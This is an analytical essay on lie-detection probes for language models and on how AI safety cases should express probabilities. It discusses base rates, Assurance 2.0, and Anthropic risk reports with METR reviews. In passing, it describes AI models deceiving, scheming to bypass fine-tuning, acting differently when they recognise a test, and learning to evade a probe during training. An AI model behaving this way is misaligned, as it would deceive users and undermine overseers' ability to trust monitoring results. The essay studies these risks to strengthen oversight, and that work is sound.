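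Faulty examples can also make a probe look better than it is. In *Rift* (2026), each probe was trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and, at intermediate layers, perfectly detected lies about the other two. But every lie came from a prompt proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probes may have learned to detect the game.

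von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this kind of shortcut. They had models answer factual questions as themselves and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. One of the Goldowsky-Dill probes scored 0.862 on Llama-3.3-70B when the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true answers followed an ordinary one. When both followed the character's prompt, its score dropped to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. A new probe, whose training data included instructions to give the wrong answer, scored 0.976 in the harder test. von Klinski and colleagues designed it to withstand the confusions they had identified, and they expect that others remain.

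### Paying for understanding later

Probes are attractive because a researcher can use one to detect deception without knowing how the network produces it. Gerard Boxo's post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that this only postpones the work of understanding the network. To validate the probe, the researcher needs reliable labels, which may require knowing the model's internal state. Prompting a model to deceive may leave traces that the probe detects instead of the deception. Models trained to deceive must do so for the intended reasons, and the researcher must compare their probe scores with those of harmless models, whose responses may differ in length or style. Boxo considers probes reasonable for tasks such as detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards, where people can judge success from the text alone.

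A reply to the post points out that a developer who uses probes only to block the riskiest actions needs less certainty than this. The developer can try the probe on models trained to misbehave, then deploy it without being sure that it works, and probably still reduce the risk somewhat. The calculation supports both positions. Lowering the probability of deception from 10% to 2% is a substantial gain from an easy test, but a developer who needs 0.1% can't reach that by collecting more negative readings.

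Lowering the floor requires direct evidence about whether the probe transfers. If the probe worked on 13 independently trained deceptive models without a failure, the estimated chance of failure on the next would be 1 in 15, and the floor would be 0.7%. Getting $t$ below 0.9% this way would take about 110 such successes in a row. The 13 models of Cooney and colleagues would count as fewer than 13 because they share two closely related base models. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a model that recognises a test could make its lies easier to detect there than in deployment. Successes in tests would then be weak evidence about $t$.

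Adding a different kind of detector can help more. If the second detector also had a 10% chance of failing completely, independently of the first, and neither flagged anything, the floor would fall to 0.11%. If both failed together 5% of the time, the floor would be 0.55%. One obvious candidate is a language model that reads the tested model's reasoning. Such a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but that figure is partly due to selection, because only models that revealed their beliefs in their reasoning were included. If a model concealed its intentions there, the judge could fail in the same cases as the probe.

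### When the probe fires

Doubts about the probe's detection rate weaken the conclusion drawn from an alarm less than the conclusion drawn from silence. With the original rates and a 10% prior, one alarm raises the probability of deception to 91%. With the learned detection rate and a 10% chance that the probe does not transfer, one alarm still raises it to 90%. The probability after an alarm depends mainly on the false alarm rate and how rare deception is.

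Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If it monitors everyday use, where 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, less than 9%, are real. The table gives this share for other rates, with the detection rate kept at 95%.

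| Deceptive responses | False alarm rate 0.1% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 49% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Such alarms can still be useful. A reviewer who reads the 1,094 flagged responses instead of all 100,000 will see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. If a probe flags 3 of 300 honest responses, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. If 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, that interval means anywhere from 3% to 32% of alarms could be real. The rate also varies with the kind of text. Deception probes often flag fiction and role-play, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts produced too many false alarms on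 another.

A second alarm from the same model would raise the probability from 9% to 90% if false alarms were independent. But if the first alarm came from an honest model writing a story, the next page will probably set off another, so the second alarm would barely change the probability.

An honest model should trigger about 10 false alarms in 1,000 tests, and the chance of it triggering none is about 1 in 23,000. If the probe stays silent in all 1,000 tests, the developer has therefore probably set the threshold too high for them, and the detection rate measured elsewhere may not apply. To reset the threshold using the model's own responses, the developer would need to know that those responses are honest, which is what the probe was meant to establish.

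## Whether safety cases should state a probability

A deception probe that raises no alarm might lower the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to 0.6%, or only to 9.6%, depending on how well it works on that model. Readers of a safety case that reports only the missing alarm can't tell which. One remedy would be to require a probability. The argument for this requirement has four premises:

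1. Interpretability evidence is an estimate.
2. Nobody can weigh evidence of unstated strength against other evidence.
3. Researchers can quantify its uncertainty well enough to inform a decision.
4. The people who decide will use the figure well.

A safety case can include one probability in its claim and another for how confident the developer is in the argument for that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster who predicts sun all day and is right 19 times out of 20 can add that they are 95% confident in the forecast. Similarly, a developer might claim that a probe catches at least 76% of a model's deceptive responses, and be 90% confident in the argument for that claim. Developers can usually be more confident in a weaker claim, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

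### Whether there is anything to estimate

A probe result is an estimate, even though researchers can record every activation exactly and rerun any input. The probe's direction comes from a finite set of labelled examples, and a safety case makes claims about inputs that nobody has run yet.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares interpretability results without uncertainty estimates to a clinical trial that reports an effect without a confidence interval, which few people would trust. It asks researchers to report confidence sets or posterior distributions over explanations and, if several explanations fit equally well, to report all of them instead of picking one.

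A more practical objection is that a probe only has to be useful. The same paper responds that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no null model or error bar. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, but a safety case is not exploratory. The extra computation is also modest, since a bootstrap can reuse stored activations.

The first premise therefore holds, but it justifies only error bars on a direction, a layer or a detection rate. Getting from these error bars to the probability that a system is safe requires further assumptions.

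### Weighing evidence without a probability

Verbal descriptions of probability can mislead decision-makers. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Officials had described its prospects as a "fair chance", which people understood differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure.

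Engineers weigh evidence without giving every argument a probability. The aviation standard DO-178C sets five levels of rigour for aircraft software and lists 71 objectives for the most critical level, and regulators can check whether a manufacturer has met them. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide how much assurance is enough.

The second premise is also too strong because a developer can state the strength of evidence without stating the probability of the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures such as

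$$\log\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)},$$

which compares how probable the evidence $E$ is if the claim $C$ is true and if it is false. Suppose the claim is that a model is honest and the evidence is one response without an alarm. For a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, the ratio inside the logarithm is $0.99/0.05$, or about 20. At a detection rate of 5%, roughly what one probe achieved on models trained to lie, the ratio is $0.99/0.95$, or 1.04.

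Readers can multiply their own prior odds of honesty by this ratio. The developer then doesn't have to defend a prior probability of deception, which is often the most disputed number in the calculation.

### How Assurance 2.0 passes confidence upwards

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, calculates a probability for the top claim of a safety case. Assessors first check that each claim follows logically from the claims below it. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. The developer has to refute each defeater, accept it as a residual doubt, or fix the problem it describes. Assessors assign probabilities only after these steps.

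For a deception probe, the evidence might be its scores on a set of tests. The first claim would describe the measurement, for example that no score crossed the threshold. The second would interpret it, concluding that the model did not deceive in those tests. This inference depends on the probe working on this model, a condition called a sideclaim. Assessors estimate the probability of the second claim given the first and multiply it by their confidence in the sideclaim.

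Suppose they are 99% confident in the model's honesty after one silent reading if the probe works, and 90% confident that it does. The method then gives $0.99 \times 0.90 = 89\%$. The Bayesian calculation in the previous section gave 98% for the same case. The method's figure is lower because the multiplication leaves out the possibility that the probe fails and the model is honest anyway. The 89% is better understood as the probability that the argument holds, which is usually lower than the probability that its conclusion is true.

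Higher in the argument, several subclaims support one parent claim. Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The parent claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Its three subclaims were that the developer could detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more days, and shut the system down within one more day. Multiplying illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these subclaims gives about 22% for the parent claim.

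A more cautious rule adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The doubts here are 52%, 19% and 44%. Their sum is 115%, which exceeds 100%, so the rule does not guarantee any confidence in the parent claim.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated that each of the seven components in their fragment, including sideclaims, would need about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. By the same method, each component of a 1,000-component argument would need 99.995%. Multiplying confidences this way makes thorough safety cases look worse than short ones, because every additional claim with any doubt lowers the overall confidence.

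Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either rule for general use. Their example with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 shows that the right calculation depends on how the subclaims support the parent claim.

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 0.55 |
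| All are necessary and independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | Product of conditional confidences (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
| Each addresses the whole problem, with fully overlapping coverage | Largest confidence | 0.90 |
| Each addresses the whole problem, independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

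The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150, even though the three starting confidences are the same. For the cyberattack example, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying was correct, because each step depends on the previous one and the estimates already accounted for this.

A developer who uses the last row of the table to combine two deception detectors can overstate their confidence that a model is honest. Suppose one detector alone would leave us 95% confident that the model is honest, and the other alone 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. But if we were already 80% confident before using either detector, both figures include that prior, and multiplying the doubts counts it twice. If the detectors err independently, Bayes' theorem gives 97.7% confidence, which is a doubt of 2.3%.

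A safety case also has to deal with residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if its risk is above an agreed threshold, and the developer must then treat it as a defeater. Minor doubts are acceptable if their number and combined severity stay manageable, so ten might be fine but a hundred might be too many. Assessors can ignore the doubts that remain or assign each a probability of having no effect.

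By this standard, doubt about whether a probe transfers to a new model is significant. In the earlier example with ten readings that detected no deception, a 10% chance that the probe did not transfer accounted for almost all the remaining probability of deception.

Barrett and colleagues found a harder case in attacks that don't exist yet. Nobody can test a system for these, so the researchers' safety case relied on monitoring after release. But the monitoring might miss a new attack, and assessing the remaining doubt requires knowing how harmful that attack would be.

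### Counterexamples to quantified confidence

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examines twelve techniques. Graydon and Holloway changed the examples published with the techniques and found implausible results for nine. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce.

One technique scores how strongly the evidence supports a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence that the developer had dealt with each. They then replaced the evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that it remained a problem. Support for the claim that all the hazards were under control fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad evidence about this one. When they relabelled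 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system, support fell to 0.079.

Another technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when assessors were 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. Lowering their confidence in the list to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only to 86.4%. A third technique could give a list of hazards a very high rating even if two completely incompetent engineers had compiled and checked it, provided they worked independently and kept records of their training.

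Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would have rejected these arguments before calculating anything. Assessors could not accept that a hazard was controlled when the evidence showed otherwise, or that a list was complete when they were only 0.1% confident in it. Even without that check, the 0.1% would have reduced confidence in safety to about 0.09%, because their method also multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim.

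The reply works for these extreme cases, but it moves the hard decision to an earlier yes-or-no judgment. Assessors must decide whether each subclaim is true before they may assign it a probability. For a deception probe, one subclaim is that the probe works on the model in question. The test results in the previous section don't justify accepting that subclaim, so the assessment would stop there, and the safety case would give no probability for its most important step.

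The problem of relabelled hazards also remains, in a milder form. If two equally important subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, their average is 72.5%. Splitting the first subclaim into ten parts, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because confidence in the parts would normally differ from confidence in the whole. Giving the ten parts a combined weight equal to the original subclaim's restores the average to 72.5%, but then someone has to justify the weights.

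Graydon and Holloway want evidence that people who use a technique get trustworthy answers, though they don't argue that probability theory is wrong. Figures should be similar when different assessors judge the same argument, and when different acceptable arguments are made for the same system. Over time, systems given higher confidence should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby respond with reasoning and small examples, so Assurance 2.0 has not yet passed such tests.

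The input figures are also a problem. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters was real. The panel gave the defeater "models scheme and bypass fine-tuning" a probability of 19%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over ten runs. Its forecasts had been better calibrated than those of a forecasting website on a selected set of questions. But the standard deviation measures only how much the estimate changes between runs. Graydon and Holloway note that a technique can be perfectly repeatable and still be useless, for example if it always returns "medium confidence".

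### Errors outside the calculation

A very small probability can also give false comfort, because the calculation itself may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby include this possibility with the formula

$$R = P_{\text{ok}}\,R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}})\,R_{\neg\text{ok}},$$

where $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $R_{\text{ok}}$ is the risk if it is, and $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ is the risk without the argument.

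In the previous section, ten silent readings gave a probability of deception of 3 in 100 million if the probe was certain to transfer. Suppose a developer is 99% sure of that calculation and would otherwise put the probability at 10%. The total is then

$$0.99 \times 0.00000003 + 0.01 \times 0.10 \approx 0.001.$$

The result is 1 in 1,000, more than 30,000 times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, so a reader given only the original figure would learn almost nothing about the actual risk.

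The chance that a safety argument based on interpretability is wrong will probably stay well above zero. To show that a network has no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to rule one out even in the parts they don't understand. Networks can represent many concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons, and the tools for separating these concepts leave errors that could hide such a mechanism. Tests of behaviour also have serious weaknesses, so the limits of interpretability aren't a reason to rely on those tests instead.

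A developer who needs 99.9% reliability is unlikely to get it from interpretability alone. A probe can still reduce the risk, especially if it makes different mistakes from the other safeguards. Interpretability's limits are a reason to report modest probabilities with wide ranges rather than leave probabilities out. Without them, readers would find it harder to see how far the evidence falls short of 99.9%.

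### How decision-makers use a figure

The fourth premise is about people, and there is little direct evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a failure involving numbers as well as the one involving words. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

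A safety case that gives a figure also needs a rule for deciding whether that figure is good enough. Graydon and Holloway point out that a reader who sees "80% confidence" can't tell whether that is too little to put a system into service, barely enough or plenty. Few of the techniques they reviewed came with such a rule. A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the result can justify release with almost any number.

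Developers also have a motive to reach a high figure. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers look for flaws in a safety case, much as a prosecutor challenges the defence. For probes, reviewers could choose the test models and the prior for transfer, since small changes in either can greatly affect the result.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing the decision-maker as well as the system. The decision-maker would write a short safety case arguing that they understand enough to decide. They would have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it, and list what they don't understand.

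One question in a test of this kind for a probe could be how the probability of deception after ten silent readings changes if the chance of no transfer is 50% instead of 10%. Someone who understands the argument would know that it rises about fivefold, from 1.1% to 5.3%, and that more silent readings won't lower it. The proposal is promising but unproven. It includes two worked scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but no trials with real decision-makers yet.

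Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on tests just before release, whereas engineers in other industries gather evidence from the first design decisions until a system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices made throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is only one step. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case serves only to approve a decision already made.

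A probability can mislead if it describes only the final test. For example, if a developer trained a model until a deception probe stopped firing, the model might have learned to avoid the probe instead of becoming honest. A safety case would have to include that history, because it makes the probe's failure to fire weaker evidence that the model is honest.

### Between a single number and a word

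A safety case can use several kinds of statement that are neither a bare probability nor a vague word. The table applies four of them to the earlier example of a probe that caught 19 of 20 deceptive responses and then flagged nothing in ten tests of a new model. The assumptions are again a 1% false alarm rate and a deceptive model that would deceive in every test.

| Type of statement | Example | What readers must judge |
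|---|---|---|
| Interval with assumptions | The probe catches 76% to 99% of deceptive responses, if the 20 examples are typical of this model | Whether the examples are typical |
| Range over priors | The probability of deception is between 0.1% and 33% | Which part of the range is plausible |
| Conservative Bayesian bound | The probability of deception is at most 1.2%, given two stated judgments | Whether to accept the judgments |
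| Verbal confidence with reasons | Deception is unlikely, and the main doubt is whether the probe works on this model | How large the risk and the doubt are |

The interval describes the measured detection rate well, but it applies to the new model only if the examples are typical of that model. This condition matters more than the interval's width, because more examples of the same kind would narrow the interval without being any more typical of the new model.

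The range over priors comes from varying the prior probability of deception from 1% to 50% and the chance of no transfer from 10% to 50%. Its width is useful because it shows that the result depends mostly on judgments that the ten tests cannot settle. A reader who accepts a narrower range of priors can calculate a narrower range of results.

A conservative Bayesian bound needs fewer judgments because assessors state only the parts of a prior that they can defend, then calculate the worst result compatible with those parts. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that combining subjective confidence with a record of failure-free testing can produce credible worst-case estimates of reliability.

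Suppose assessors will say only that the prior probability of deception is at most 10%, and that they are at least 90% sure the probe catches half or more of this model's deceptive responses. In the worst case, it catches exactly half with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1. The probability that it misses ten deceptive responses is then

$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101.$$

An honest model would produce ten silent readings with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. Bayes' theorem therefore gives a probability of deception of at most

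$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.101}{0.10 \times 0.101 + 0.90 \times 0.904} \approx 1.2\%.$$

The bound is barely higher than the 1.1% from the fuller calculation, although it needs no detailed distribution for the detection rate. It still depends on 90% confidence, which published tests of deception probes give little reason to hold. At 50% confidence, the bound rises to 5.8%.

Stating confidence in words is most useful for doubts that nobody can sensibly quantify, such as whether the definition of deception is right. The words need a key giving the probability range each one covers, or readers will misinterpret them, as happened with "fair chance".

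Different parts of a safety case need different kinds of probability statement. A developer can give an interval for the detection rate and a likelihood ratio for readings that detect nothing. The probability of deception should appear as a bound or a range, next to the assumption that affects it most. A single percentage for the whole system would depend on all these judgments without showing them.

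### Risk reports in 2026

Developers often summarise risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development as very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that rating.

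Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still support "very low". The ratings alone don't show whether the risk had risen by half or tenfold.

The August report also shows why verbal judgments are difficult to combine. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". Of the four supporting subclaims, two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models and on an alignment assessment. The other two, which concern how training might produce it, are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

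Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. Multiplying the four doubts, as Assurance 2.0 does for independent evidence, leaves a doubt of 0.2%. If the four lines of evidence all had the same blind spots, the doubt would stay at 15%. "Very unlikely" reasonably describes 0.2%, but hardly 15%. A reader therefore needs to know how much the lines of evidence overlap, which four separate probabilities would not show either.

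Outside reviewers have used similar words. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

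In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two organisations could therefore agree that the risk was "low" and still disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

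A single probability can hide a disagreement about misalignment. Suppose that two reviewers both put the probability of serious harm at 1%, and that harm requires a model to be both misaligned and capable enough to cause it. One reviewer puts the probability of misalignment at 2% and of sufficient capability at 50%, while the other reverses these figures. If the next model is certainly capable enough and nothing else changes, the first reviewer's estimate of serious harm rises to 2% and the second's to 50%. A safety case that stated both probabilities would show this difference before the next model arrived.
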